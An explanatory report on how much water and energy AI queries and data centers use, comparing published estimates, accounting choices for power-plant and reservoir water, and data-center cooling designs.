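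### Reasoning, long documents, video and agents

Google's median is for a fairly light task. MIT Technology Review's *Google has released data on how much energy an AI prompt uses* reports that Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, said asking Gemini for a detailed synopsis of dozens of books would probably take more energy. The article adds that reasoning models may also use more because they take more steps before answering.

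Token counts give a rough idea of how much more energy reasoning models use. During training, Olmo 3's reasoning models generated over 10,000 tokens per attempt on average, and up to 32,768. At 0.42 watt-hours per 500 tokens, 10,000 tokens would use 8.4 watt-hours, 20 times as much as a one-page reply.

Morrison and colleagues' own data suggest a higher number. They measured the chips' power use and estimated the rest of the data center's. Writing the practice answers for the larger reasoning model took about 86,000 kilowatt-hours, and the training step processed 18.7 billion tokens. That is 46 watt-hours per 10,000 tokens for the whole data center, or 38 at the servers. Morrison and colleagues consider this energy use per token comparable to a commercial service's. It may be higher, since the models could have written text that the training step never used. Training problems also tend to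 be hard, and most questions to a chatbot need less work.

Epoch AI's estimate of almost 40 watt-hours for a query with 200 pages attached suggests that long inputs can take just as much energy. *How much energy does AI really use?* (Peters, 2025) reports an outside estimate of up to 40 watt-hours for a prompt to GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after Altman published his figure. That is believable for a single long reasoning task, but it can't have been the average. At 40 watt-hours each, 2.5 billion messages a day would use over 36 terawatt-hours a year, almost a tenth of what all the world's data centers used in 2024.

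Google's figure doesn't cover images or video. MIT Technology Review reports that other analyses, including its own, found that both can require much more energy than text. But generating an image does not always use more energy than generating a written answer. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* quotes experts who point out that image generators often have fewer parameters than large text models.

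Agents, AI systems that call models and tools many times to carry out a task, have the widest range. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026), a review of 75 studies, concludes that an agent can use "one to several orders of magnitude" more energy than a single reply, depending on the number of calls. The review includes no new measurements, so the agent figures below are simply 10 to 1,000 times the illustrative query.

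The table applies the same water factors to all of these estimates, with a WUE of 1.0, a PUE of 1.1 and an EWIF of 3. If a source doesn't say whether its energy figure includes overhead, the table treats it as energy at the servers.

| Task | Energy at the servers | Direct water | Total water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt (Elsworth and colleagues) | 0.22 Wh | 0.2 mL | 0.9 mL |
| Average ChatGPT query (Altman) | 0.34 Wh | 0.3 mL | 1.5 mL |
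| 500-token reply (*The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data*) | 0.42 Wh | 0.4 mL | 1.8 mL |
| Average chatbot prompt (Ren, implied) | 2.7 Wh | 2.7 mL | 12 mL |
| 10,000 tokens of reasoning (from Morrison and colleagues) | 8 to 38 Wh | 8 to 38 mL | 36 to 160 mL |
| 200 pages attached (Epoch AI), or a demanding GPT-5 prompt (Peters) | Up to 40 Wh | Up to 40 mL | Up to 170 mL |
| Agent, 10 to 1,000 times a short query (Bahi and colleagues) | 3 to 300 Wh | 3 to 300 mL | 13 mL to 1.3 L |

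A few heavy tasks can raise the average substantially. If 5 percent of prompts used 40 watt-hours and the rest used 0.3, the mean would be about 2.3 watt-hours, close to what Ren's estimate implies. So Ren could be right about the average prompt in 2026 while a short question still uses about as much as Altman said in 2025.

A defensible estimate for a short text query is 0.3 to 2.6 milliliters of water in total, including up to 0.5 milliliters that evaporates at the data center. The low end combines Google's energy figure with the Texas cluster's water factors. The high end uses 0.42 watt-hours, Google's WUE and Berkeley Lab's figure for power plants. With the same two sets of water factors, a heavy task of 8 to 40 watt-hours uses about 13 to 245 milliliters. A half-liter bottle covers about 200 to 1,500 short queries but only 2 to 40 heavy ones, and an agent that works for hours could use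 more than a bottle on a single job.

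## Whether to count the water used by power plants

In the worked example of a short query, about three quarters of the water evaporates at power plants. Leaving that water out cuts the estimate to about a quarter of its size, or to zero if the data center uses dry cooling. National totals depend on the choice even more. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023, according to Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*. It also estimated that they consumed 211 billion gallons indirectly, or 92.5 percent of the total, according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Center for Water Policy talks about the extreme amounts of water used*.

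Both sides accept that power plants use this water, but they disagree about whether to add it to data centers' cooling water and attribute the sum to AI. Ren and his co-authors add the two. Masley often quotes the sum, but he thinks it misleads people who are worried about drinking water.

### Reasons to count it

A query needs electricity, and it needs cooling only because the servers turn that electricity into heat. Li and colleagues point out that AI developers routinely publish their models' carbon emissions but not their water use, and that a carbon figure is no substitute for a water figure. Over five days in April 2022, the carbon and water intensities of Virginia's electricity had a correlation of only 0.06.

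Five days is a short sample, but a weak correlation makes physical sense. Nuclear plants emit almost no carbon, yet those with cooling towers evaporate a lot of water. *ThirstyFLOPS* (2025), a study of supercomputers, also warns that low-carbon power isn't always low-water power. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group, estimates that a typical data center uses about 80 percent as much water off-site as on-site if the local utility relies more on gas, and about 215 percent as much if it relies more on nuclear. So the move to nuclear, wind and solar that Altman called for in New Delhi could raise or lower ChatGPT's indirect water use, depending on the mix.

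*Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) points out that the extra water power plants use when data centers are dry-cooled may also come from other river basins. The data center's town would record the saving, but people who share a river with the power plant would not benefit from it.

*The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi and Dominici, 2026) argues on practical grounds for counting both cooling water and the water used by power plants. It models 472 very large American data centers, which together use about 116 terawatt-hours of electricity and 300 billion liters of water a year. Power plants account for three quarters of the water. Three of the 24 grid regions account for 59 percent of the power plants' water, so a few decisions about new plants could save a great deal. Cooling water is more spread out, with 16 of 85 river basins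 accounting for 51 percent. The paper concludes that regulators shouldn't judge a state like Virginia only by its local cooling permits, because much of the water its data centers use goes into generating their electricity.

Indirect water is usually the larger part, but not always. The OECD's *Ways to minimise water use related to AI operations* puts it at 80 percent or more of the total in many regions, while *ThirstyFLOPS* gives almost 47 percent for the supercomputer Polaris. Direct water is larger wherever a site's WUE exceeds its PUE times the local EWIF. Li and colleagues cite a data center in Arizona that evaporated 9 liters per kilowatt-hour in summer. Their figures for Microsoft's Arizona site imply that power plants would have used about 6 liters.

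### Reasons to keep it separate

Masley's main objection is that effectively none of the water that power plants use is drinkable. Readers who see that AI uses billions of gallons may picture tap water, but most of it came untreated from a river or lake. Han and colleagues left this water out of their study for the same reason, but they still think it matters for rivers, because steam-driven power plants account for 42.5 percent of water withdrawals in the contiguous United States, about the same as crop irrigation. Ren co-wrote both papers and counted this water in only one of them. The two choices are consistent because the strain on a town's water system is a different problem from the strain on a region's rivers.

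The water that power plants use often comes from outside the data center's area, and *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) notes that water may be much scarcer or more plentiful there. In a single total, a liter from a dry basin in Arizona counts the same as one from a large eastern river. In Guidi and Dominici's model, the most worrying direct use is in the West and South-Central states, while the most worrying indirect use is mainly in the East.

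The distant water use may still be harmful. Kirsten James of Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors, told Latitude Media that much of the electricity in the states her group studied comes from "areas exposed to water stress and drought." Guidi and Dominici can't determine how harmful it is, because they assign indirect water use to whole grid regions rather than tracing it to the rivers that supply the power plants, and they measure water stress where the data centers are.

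Masley also objects that people rarely count power-plant water for anything else. By his figures, a bath holds about 160 liters, and heating the water takes another 10 liters at a power plant. Few people would include those 10 liters when asked how much water a bath uses. A digital clock uses no water in the house but about 0.2 liters a day at the power plant.

Masley is right about most everyday comparisons. The figure for office buildings in Virginia's audit, for example, doesn't include the water used to generate their electricity, so comparing it with ChatGPT's full total would overstate ChatGPT's relative use. But this is a reason to compare figures that count the same kinds of water, and it doesn't show that indirect water should be left out. Masley's figure of 1,600 liters a day for an average American includes water for generating electricity, so he is right to compare it with a figure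 for prompts that also includes it.

Publishing the direct and indirect figures separately would answer most of these objections. Guidi and Dominici recommend this, as does Masanet. A town deciding whether to supply a data center could use the direct figure, and someone asking how much water AI uses altogether could add the two. The sum is less certain than it looks because the indirect figure depends on some arbitrary conventions.

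### How generating electricity uses water

Coal plants, nuclear plants and most large gas plants boil water to make steam, which turns a turbine. The plant then has to cool the steam back into water to boil it again. The steam stays in a sealed circuit, and most of the water lost comes from the separate supply that cools it.

Power plants cool their steam in two main ways. In once-through cooling, a plant takes water from a river or lake, runs it past the steam pipes once and returns nearly all of it, warmer. A plant with a cooling tower reuses the same water many times but evaporates part of it on each pass. Once-through plants therefore withdraw far more water, while plants with towers usually consume more.

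American power plants withdraw an average of about 43.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour and consume about 3.1, according to Li and colleagues. Xylem's global total works out to about 45 liters per kilowatt-hour, which supports the suspicion that it was for withdrawals. Masanet found that commonly cited EWIFs for particular types of plant range from zero to over 200 liters for withdrawal, and from zero to just under 5 for consumption if the highest values for hydropower are left out.

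Hydroelectric dams use almost no cooling water, but water evaporates from the reservoirs they create. Power companies and their suppliers also use water before any electricity is generated, for example to wash coal, refine oil, irrigate crops for biofuel, and make solar panels and turbines. Some published EWIFs include this upstream water, and others count only the water used at the plant or evaporated from the reservoir.

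A grid's EWIF is the average for its types of plant, weighted by how much electricity each type generates. Li and colleagues put it at about 1.3 liters per kilowatt-hour in Texas, 2.4 in Virginia, 5.0 in Arizona and 9.5 in Washington State. Like Guidi and Dominici, they use the mix of plants on the local grid, even if a company has paid for wind or solar power elsewhere. A company that counted those purchases could report much less indirect water use without changing how much water the nearby plants evaporate.

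### Reservoir evaporation

Washington's figure is so high because the state gets most of its electricity from dams. The calculated water use of a kilowatt-hour of hydropower depends mainly on two accounting choices.

One choice is whether to count gross or net evaporation. Gross evaporation is everything that evaporates from the reservoir. Net evaporation subtracts what the river, soil and plants on the same land would have lost before the dam. The other choice is how to divide the evaporation among the reservoir's uses, since many reservoirs also store water for irrigation, control floods or are used for boating.

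Masanet shows the effect of this choice using American figures from a single earlier study. Attributing all of the gross evaporation to electricity gives 84 liters per kilowatt-hour. Counting only net evaporation, and dividing it equally among each reservoir's uses, gives 4.32. The first figure is almost 20 times the second, though both describe the same dams and electricity. Withdrawal figures for hydropower can be over a thousand times higher than consumption figures, because some analysts count all the water that flows through the turbines, even though it continues down the river.

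Guidi and Dominici used 8.0 liters of water per kilowatt-hour for hydropower and also tested a value of zero. The difference between the two totals implies that dams supply about 12 of the 116 terawatt-hours in their model, so we can calculate what the total would be with each of Masanet's two values.

| Water charged to hydropower, L/kWh | Indirect water, billion liters a year | Total water, billion liters a year | Indirect share |
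|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Guidi and Dominici's test) | 128 | 202 | 63% |
| 4.32 (net, shared) | about 180 | about 255 | 71% |
| 8.0 (Guidi and Dominici's baseline) | 226 | 300 | 75% |
| 84 (gross, all charged to power) | about 1,160 | about 1,230 | 94% |

Dams supply only about a tenth of the electricity, but the choice of how to count their water can change the total sixfold. Indirect water is the larger part of the total in every row, so the case for counting it doesn't depend on how dams are treated, though the amount is much less certain.

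Attributing all of a reservoir's gross evaporation to electricity is hard to defend if the reservoir also irrigates farms. Counting only the net evaporation and dividing it among the reservoir's uses is more reasonable if the aim is to apportion water already lost because of dams. There is a good case for counting no reservoir evaporation when estimating the effect of one more query, because a reservoir evaporates about the same amount whether or not someone uses ChatGPT.

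How reservoir evaporation is counted affects some of the best-known estimates. Li and colleagues took their EWIFs from a 2020 guide by the World Resources Institute, a research organization. Masanet reports that the guide counts gross evaporation and attributes all of it to hydropower. That supports Masley's complaint about the figures for Washington State, but it matters much less in Texas, which has little hydropower.

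Masley also thinks Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's average of 4.35 liters per kilowatt-hour rests on "a few weird assumptions", so he halves it to about 2 to be cautious. Halving is a crude correction, but the result is close to Guidi and Dominici's baseline, which works out to 1.95, or about 1.1 without hydropower.

Differences like these probably explain why national totals vary so much. EnergyTech's *Water, More than Power, May Prove Critical Challenge* cites a Bluefield Research estimate that American data centers indirectly consume about 54 billion gallons a year, about a quarter of Berkeley Lab's 211 billion. Berkeley Lab's figures imply that the data centers used about 177 terawatt-hours of electricity, so Bluefield's total works out to 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is close to Guidi and Dominici's figure without hydropower, so Bluefield may have left out reservoirs.

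Masley's estimate that data centers account for 0.2 percent of the country's freshwater consumption also depends on the choice of EWIF. Berkeley Lab's figures add up to about 625 million gallons a day, which is at least two and a half times his total and nearly 0.5 percent of the country's consumption. A low EWIF would give a result closer to his.

### A model built without cooling water

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, the study of the Olmo 3 models by Morrison and colleagues, is an unusually clear case of indirect water. Because the Texas data center used no cooling water, their total is simply the project's electricity times the EWIF:

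12.3 million kWh × 1.29 L/kWh ≈ 15.9 million liters

Morrison and colleagues estimate that manufacturing the hardware took another 40,000 liters, about a quarter of 1 percent. They call the estimate rough because the makers of AI chips don't publish the data. It is also far below Ren's guess that counting embodied water would multiply the total by ten or more.

| Stage of the project | Water, million liters |
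|---|---|
| Experiments, failed runs and other development | 10.7 |
| Generating training data | 2.6 |
| Final training runs | 2.5 |
| Making the hardware | 0.04 |

A company that reported only cooling water could truthfully say that the Olmo 3 models used none. At Li and colleagues' national average of 3.142 liters per kilowatt-hour, generating the same electricity would have used about 39 million liters, and at Berkeley Lab's 4.52, about 56 million. The study's electricity measurement is reliable, but its figure of 1.29 liters per kilowatt-hour is less certain. Morrison and colleagues say they got it from the data center's operator and its utility, but they also credit the World Resources Institute guide, and it matches the guide's value for Texas, so it seems to be a regional average rather than a measurement of the plants that supplied the project.

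Morrison and colleagues think public discussion blames AI for water use that depends on how operators cool their buildings and how utilities generate power, a point neither side of the argument emphasizes. They want governments to encourage dry cooling, wind and solar power instead of regulating what the computers do. That is sensible, but their own results show that the amount of computing matters too. A project that ran half as many experiments of the same size would have used half as much water on them.

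### A 24-fold spread for 2030

The uncertainties multiply when analysts project national totals. Masanet used the 31 studies in his review to calculate how far apart two estimates of American consumption in 2030 could be if both used only published values in the usual formula. Multiplying terawatt-hours by liters per kilowatt-hour gives billions of liters, because a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.

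| | Low path | High path |
|---|---|---|
| IT electricity, TWh | 295 | 612 |
| WUE, L/kWh | 0.22 | 2.5 |
| PUE × EWIF, L/kWh | 1.15 | 13.3 |
| Direct water, billion liters | about 65 | about 1,530 |
| Indirect water, billion liters | about 340 | about 8,140 |
| Total, billion liters | about 400 | about 9,670 |

The high total is about 24 times the low one. Electricity demand is about twice as high, and the water factors account for the rest of the difference. On the low path, raising only the WUE from 0.22 to 2.5 would multiply the total by 2.7, while raising only the indirect factor from 1.15 to 13.3 would multiply it by almost 10. So the assumption about power plants' water use affects the total more in this comparison than the assumption about cooling, even though published values of WUE differ by a larger ratio than published EWIFs.

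If Masley's figure for national freshwater consumption still holds in 2030, the low path would account for about 0.2 percent of it and the high path for over 5 percent. Masley could accept the low path without changing his argument, but the high path would be a serious national issue.

The high end is less believable than the low end. The high path's indirect factor combines a PUE of 1.75 with an EWIF of 7.6. Masanet traced that EWIF through two earlier publications to data from 1995 to 2000, when the country's power plants were very different. None of the 12 companies whose 2024 reports Han and colleagues used had an average WUE above 1.36 or a PUE above 1.46. The high path assumes worse figures for the whole country in 2030 than any of those companies had.

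The low path is optimistic in other ways. Its WUE of 0.22 assumes many operators will have moved to advanced liquid cooling, and its PUE of 1.04 is better than any of the 12 companies achieved. Its EWIF of 1.11 is Guidi and Dominici's value without hydropower, which Masanet carried forward unchanged from 2026.

Less extreme inputs narrow the range. With a WUE of 0.6, a PUE of 1.2 and an EWIF between 2 and 4.5, data centers would consume 3 to 6 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity. At Masanet's two levels of demand, that comes to between 0.9 and 3.7 trillion liters in 2030, or about 0.5 to 2 percent of national freshwater consumption. Cooling water alone would be 0.1 to 0.2 percent. These figures cover all data center work, of which ChatGPT is a small part. Masley's claim that the national total is negligible is much easier to defend for cooling water alone than for cooling and power-plant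 water combined.

### Choices that analysts don't justify

Masanet scored each of the 31 studies on 14 practices, such as defining terms and explaining assumptions. The scores depend partly on his own judgment, but he published his scoring rules and his reason for each score.

Reporting was worst for hydropower. Of the studies that estimated indirect water, 85 percent neither mentioned that their EWIFs might include hydropower nor explained how they counted evaporation from reservoirs. Readers of those studies can't tell whether a large total comes from power plants that use a lot of water or from the way reservoir evaporation was counted.

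The studies often didn't justify their other inputs either. Over half gave no reason for the electricity demand, WUE or EWIF they chose, and about two thirds gave none for PUE. Most stated the values they used, but many just took them from earlier work. About three quarters or more used a WUE or PUE that didn't clearly fit the places, years or types of data center in question, and two thirds had the same problem with EWIF. Some projected water use years ahead while assuming that neither cooling nor the power grid would change.

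Data center operators are partly to blame, because they rarely publish figures for individual sites. But analysts can cite the source of a borrowed number and test how much their results depend on it. About a third of the studies neither analyzed nor discussed the uncertainty in their results.

### What to ask of a total

Readers of any total first need to know whether it refers to withdrawal or consumption, since the two differ about 14-fold for American electricity. If the total includes power plants, the analyst should report direct and indirect water use separately and explain how the EWIF accounts for reservoirs. It also helps to know how old the data are and whether the EWIF describes the local grid or the electricity a company has bought by contract.

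Masanet found that only 7 of the 18 studies that compared data centers with something familiar did so fairly and cited a source. The same problem affects Morrison and colleagues' claim that Olmo 3 took as much water as an average American consumes in 140 years. That works out to about 310 liters a day, which appears to be the amount a person draws from the public supply, most of which homes return to the sewer. Masley's figure of 1,600 liters a day does count consumption, and by that figure Olmo 3 took about 27 years' worth of water.

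## How data centers are cooled and where the water goes

A data center's direct water use depends mainly on how it gets rid of heat. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment has to shed about 100 megawatts of heat day and night. Some sites that size evaporate around a billion liters of water a year to do it, while others evaporate almost none.

Masanet divides on-site water into five uses: kitchens and toilets, humidifiers, the first filling of the pipes, cooling towers, and coolers that spray water into the air. Where a site has cooling towers or spray coolers, they usually use far more water than everything else. Humidifiers, which keep the air moist enough to prevent static electricity, generally need little, though Han and colleagues say they may use millions of gallons a year at a large site.

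### From the chip to the outside air

In the typical large data center that Masanet describes, heat passes through three loops on its way out. Between loops, a heat exchanger transfers heat from one fluid to another through a metal wall that keeps them from mixing.

The server loop removes heat from the computing equipment. In an air-cooled data center, fans blow cool air through the racks and then over coils of cold water, which absorb the heat. This loop loses water only as moisture from the humidifiers, which leaves with the exhaust air. In a liquid-cooled data center, pumps push treated water, often mixed with antifreeze, through metal plates attached to the chips. Some operators immerse whole servers in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity. Either way, the liquid stays in a sealed circuit. AI hardware is driving the switch to liquid cooling, because a rack of the newest AI servers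 may draw up to 130 kilowatts, nearly 19 times the 2021 level, and air can't easily carry away that much heat.

The chilled-water loop carries heat from the server hall to a chiller. The loop is always sealed, and operators only occasionally flush and refill it to remove contaminants. The chiller works like a kitchen refrigerator, using an electric compressor to move heat from a cold side to a hot side. The compressor's electricity also turns into heat, so a site with cooling towers evaporates more water when its chillers are running.

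The outdoor loop picks up the heat on the chiller's hot side and releases it, usually into the air. At a site with all three loops, nearly all the evaporation happens in this one. The outdoor loop can be open or sealed, and even a sealed loop may have water sprayed on its outside.

Many sites leave out a loop or bypass it for part of the year. Some chillers stand outdoors with fans that blow air over their hot coils, so they need no outdoor loop. Other sites draw outside air through the servers and blow it back out. When the weather is cool enough, many operators switch off the chiller and connect the server side directly to the outdoor equipment. Engineers call this "free cooling" because it needs no refrigeration, but if the outdoor equipment is a cooling tower, it still evaporates water.

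### How a cooling tower works

In an open cooling tower, warm water from the building sprays down from the top while outside air flows up through it. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it. The rest collects at the bottom, cool enough to cool the building again, and the air leaves warm and humid.

Basic physics gives a good idea of how much water this takes. Evaporating a liter of water at 30°C absorbs about 2,430 kilojoules, and a kilowatt-hour is 3,600 kilojoules. To remove one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone, a tower therefore needs:

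3,600 ÷ 2,430 ≈ 1.5 liters

Real towers vary around this figure. They need less water in cold weather, because the air carries off some of the heat just by warming up. They need more if chillers add heat, or if the outside air is so hot that evaporation has to cool the air as well as the water. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) simulated liquid-cooled data centers in 57 cities around the world. With evaporative cooling, the data centers used between 0.38 and 2.63 liters of water per kilowatt-hour, with a median of 1.21. The highest figures were in hot, dry climates.

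Minerals don't evaporate, so the water that stays in a tower gets steadily saltier and would eventually leave scale on the equipment. Operators regularly drain some of it, which they call blowdown, and top the tower up with fresh water. The amount they drain depends on how salty they let the water get:

blowdown = evaporation ÷ (C − 1)

Here C, the "cycles of concentration", is the ratio of dissolved solids in the tower water to those in the fresh supply. Zhang and colleagues assume a C of 9, so of every nine liters supplied, eight evaporate and one drains to the sewer. They count the drained liter in their WUE, so evaporation alone is about a ninth lower than their figures. American data centers consume 75 percent of the water they withdraw, which would correspond to a C of 4 if all of that water went to towers. Raising C reduces withdrawal and sewage but not evaporation.

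Closed-circuit, or closed-loop, towers keep the liquid from the building inside a coil and spray separate water over the outside. They protect the cooling equipment from dirt and scale, which is why Zhang and colleagues chose them for their simulation. As in an open tower, the spray water evaporates, and operators have to drain and replace it for the same reason.

### Spraying only in hot weather

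Adiabatic coolers use evaporation to cool air. Hot air passes through a wet pad or a fine spray, some of the water evaporates, and the air comes out cooler and more humid. It may then go straight to the servers, cool a separate stream of air through a heat exchanger, or blow over the coils of a dry cooler. An operator can turn the water off when the weather is cool enough.

Amazon says that outside air alone cools its data centers about 90 percent of the time. When the outside temperature is above roughly 85°F (29°C), the incoming air passes through a water-soaked material that cools it by five to ten degrees. Amazon reported in an earlier article that its Ohio data centers need water for cooling only 3 percent of the year.

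Water use depends heavily on the temperature at which spraying starts. Zhang and colleagues' median of 1.21 liters per kilowatt-hour assumes that the towers spray whenever the temperature is above freezing, which they call a common but conservative practice. When they delayed spraying until the outside air reached 20°C, the median fell to 0.37, and at 30°C it fell to 0.03. So two data centers with identical towers in the same city could report very different water use. But if the coolant has to be fairly cold, delaying spraying means running chillers more, which takes electricity.

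Operators can also save water by letting the servers run warmer. Amazon compared two identical data centers on one campus and found that the warmer one used about 50 percent less water. The company says server failures did not increase.

### What "closed loop" leaves out

A company that says its AI data center uses a closed loop is usually describing how the servers are cooled. The heat may still leave through towers that evaporate water all year. Axios' *Amazon touts water savings amid data center pushback* (2026) notes that sealed chip-cooling systems need little ongoing water, but that operators often use more water to remove heat from the building.

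The phrase "closed loop" can mislead even when it describes the outdoor equipment, because in a closed-circuit tower water evaporates off the outside of the loop. Masanet warns analysts that closed-loop heat rejection doesn't mean "zero-water" heat rejection.

Meta says its planned data center in Lebanon, Indiana, will have a closed-loop, liquid-cooled system that recirculates the same water, and that the site will use no water for most of the year. The company has also secured up to 8 million gallons a day from the city, which Han and colleagues say is for evaporative cooling of the building in the hottest weather. These claims can both be true, because the recirculated water runs through the pipes that cool the servers, and the city water would supply outdoor equipment on a few very hot days.

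Other closed loops end in dry equipment. Grizzel (2026), in *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers*, describes a design in which liquid absorbs heat at the processors and then flows to dry coolers outdoors. According to Grizzel, an architect at the cloud company Oracle, the system has no evaporation or blowdown, and the staff's kitchens and restrooms account for most of the daily water use. Oracle's description includes the word "non-evaporative", which is important because "closed-loop" alone would also describe Meta's site.

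The table lists the common combinations. The figures for open towers and hot-weather spraying come from company data that Han and colleagues collected, and those for closed-circuit towers come from Zhang and colleagues' simulation.

| Server side | Outdoor side | When water evaporates on site | Direct water, L/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air or liquid, with a chiller | Open cooling tower | Most of the year | About 1.2 to 1.6 |
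| Liquid, with a chiller when needed | Closed-circuit tower | Whenever the spray is on | 0.38 to 2.63 with spraying above freezing; median 0.03 with spraying only from 30°C |
| Outside air, or a sealed loop | Wet pads or spray that assist the air cooling | Hot hours only | About 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Air or liquid | Air-cooled chiller | Never | Close to zero |
| Warm liquid, no chiller | Dry cooler | Never | Close to zero |
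| Air or liquid | River, lake or sea water, used once and returned | Not at the site | High withdrawal, almost no consumption |

Liquid cooling appears in rows with high water use and in rows with almost none. A company that has switched its servers from air to liquid cooling may therefore still use evaporative cooling, which Altman said "we" had given up.

### Filling the pipes

A sealed loop still has to be filled with water. None of the 31 studies Masanet reviewed counted this water, and WUE excludes it by definition, so he estimated it for a data center with 100 megawatts of computing equipment. Such a site needs about 34,000 "tons" of cooling, a unit American engineers use for chiller capacity. The rule of thumb is 3 to 10 gallons of water per ton.

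Masanet's estimate is 470,000 to 1.5 million liters, about what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year. His rounded inputs give slightly less, 390,000 to 1.3 million liters. The estimate covers only the chilled-water loop, so a site that also has water in its server and outdoor loops would need more.

Even so, the fill is tiny compared with the water lost to evaporation. At 1.2 liters per kilowatt-hour, towers serving the same 100 megawatts would use 120,000 liters an hour, which would equal Masanet's estimated fill in 4 to 13 hours. The 8 million gallons for the site in Abilene, Texas, are about 30 million liters, far more than his estimate, but the same towers would use that much in less than two weeks.

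Filling the cooling system can still be a nuisance for a small town if it happens quickly or in a drought. Oracle's design uses water delivered by tankers, which avoids drawing it all at once from local pipes.

### Why dry cooling has cost more electricity

A dry cooler can cool a liquid only to a few degrees above the air temperature. An evaporative cooler is limited instead by the wet-bulb temperature, which is the lowest temperature that air can reach by evaporating water into it. The drier the air, the further the wet-bulb temperature is below the air temperature.

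When it is 40°C outside with 20 percent humidity, the wet-bulb temperature is only about 23°C. Han and colleagues give 29°C as a typical temperature for the building's cooling loop if the servers are air-cooled. Evaporation can cool the loop to 29°C in these conditions, but a dry cooler can't cool it below the outdoor temperature of 40°C. A site with dry cooling therefore has to run chillers, at the same time of day that other buildings are running air conditioners.

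Amazon said in October 2025 that evaporative cooling can reduce energy use by 25 to 35 percent during summer peaks, though results vary by location and climate. In 2026 it said instead that chillers typically need 25 to 35 percent more electricity, which means evaporative cooling saves only 20 to 26 percent.

It is also unclear what the percentages apply to. If Amazon means a data center's total electricity, and the evaporative site has a PUE of 1.1, the original claim implies that the dry site's PUE is between 1.47 and 1.69 at the peak. That would be very high for a modern building. Han and colleagues repeat the 25 to 35 percent figure, but in a calculation of their own they assume a PUE difference of only 0.15. The real saving at the peak is probably substantial, but 35 percent of a whole site's electricity looks like an upper limit.

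The difference over a full year is smaller, because dry cooling works well in mild weather. Han and colleagues compare two Nevada data centers belonging to the same company. The one that relied mainly on non-evaporative cooling had an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2 percent higher than the one that relied heavily on evaporation. The increase from 1.1 to 1.2 in the earlier worked example, about 9 percent, falls within that range.

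Operators balance water use against electricity use differently from place to place. Amazon has chosen not to use water for evaporative cooling in Cape Town and in Querétaro, Mexico, where water is scarce. In most places, though, it considers using some water on the hottest days better than putting a heavier load on the grid.

Han and colleagues treat water as a cheap substitute for power plants. They estimate that evaporative cooling at a site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment would need water capacity worth $12.5 million to $62.5 million and would avoid 30 megawatts of generators, which cost about $37 million in the American South and $71 million in the Northeast. But a PUE reduction of 0.15 saves only 15 megawatts at such a site, and they double that figure by assuming that data centers use half the power capacity they reserve. For 15 megawatts, the generators would cost about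 $19 million to $35 million, and evaporative cooling would be cheaper only at sites that needed fairly little water capacity.

### How warmer coolant changes the trade-off

A dry cooler can work in hotter weather if the servers can accept warmer coolant. Masanet's rule of thumb is that the outside air must be about 5°C cooler than the liquid the cooler supplies, so with coolant at 45°C, it would work in air of up to 40°C. That covers most climates for most of the year. Liquid-cooled AI hardware is starting to allow this. The chip maker Nvidia has indicated that its Vera Rubin systems can take water at up to 45°C, whereas common practice today is about 30°C.

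Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by simulating coolant temperatures from 20°C to 50°C in 19 climate zones. They looked for the lowest temperature at which a data center could do without chillers at least 99.5 percent of the time, or all but about 44 hours a year. With evaporative cooling, 33°C was enough in every climate zone, while dry cooling required 49°C. Of the 57 cities, only Abu Dhabi needed warmer coolant, by one degree for each method. At 45°C, dry cooling met the standard on 77 percent of the world's land.

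So the rule of thumb doesn't quite hold in the hottest places, where a site with 45°C coolant would still need a chiller or some spraying on some days. The simulation also used weather data for a typical year, so it didn't test exceptional heat waves.

With coolant at today's usual 30°C, evaporative liquid cooling uses less energy than dry liquid cooling. Compared with a conventional air-cooled data center, evaporative liquid cooling used 33 to 56 percent less energy for cooling, and dry liquid cooling used 25 to 50 percent less. With warmer coolant, dry cooling used less energy than evaporative cooling. Across all combinations of climate and coolant temperature, dry cooling had the lower PUE in 75.6 percent of cases, with a median of 1.075 compared with 1.083 for evaporative cooling.

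The 75.6 percent figure can't be applied directly to real data centers because Zhang and colleagues gave every coolant temperature up to 50°C equal weight, though few sites run that warm. The difference between the medians is also under 1 percent. The result depends, too, on how they ran the evaporative systems' spray pumps, which stayed on whenever the temperature was above freezing, even when the fans alone would have been enough. An operator who switched the pumps off at those times would save water and electricity. The result suggests that warm coolant can remove most of the energy penalty of dry cooling over a year, but it doesn't show that dry cooling is clearly more efficient.

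Han and colleagues argue that evaporation still helps with warm coolant, because it cools the air and lets a dry cooler's fans turn more slowly on the hottest afternoons. The simulation compares yearly averages, so it doesn't contradict this. A utility worried about its summer peak could prefer a site that sprays water for a few dozen hours, even if dry cooling uses less electricity over the year.

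Warmer coolant makes servers use more electricity, an increase that PUE doesn't show. Chips leak more current as they get hotter, and measurements on one liquid-cooled AI server suggest that its power use rises by about 0.28 percent for each degree. Going from 30°C to 45°C would therefore add about 4 percent to the servers' electricity use. Because PUE divides by that electricity use, it can improve while the site's total consumption goes up. Zhang and colleagues found that total energy use for evaporative systems was lowest with coolant at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco, where the air is already cool enough that warmer coolant saves little. Better chip cooling might reduce the extra power use, but they say it isn't yet clear whether Nvidia's new chips avoid it.

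Generating the extra electricity uses little water. If power plants use 3 liters per kilowatt-hour, 4 percent more server electricity adds about 0.13 liters of water use at the plants for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Replacing a typical cooling tower with a dry cooler saves about ten times that much water at the data center.

A larger limit is that liquid doesn't remove all the heat. Han and colleagues report that air still has to remove about 20 percent or more of the heat in a liquid-cooled AI rack, because the cold plates cover the hottest chips but not every component. The air-cooled parts need a cooler building loop, so they can't benefit from 45°C coolant. The simulation covers only cold-plate cooling, so its water and energy figures don't apply to the whole rack.

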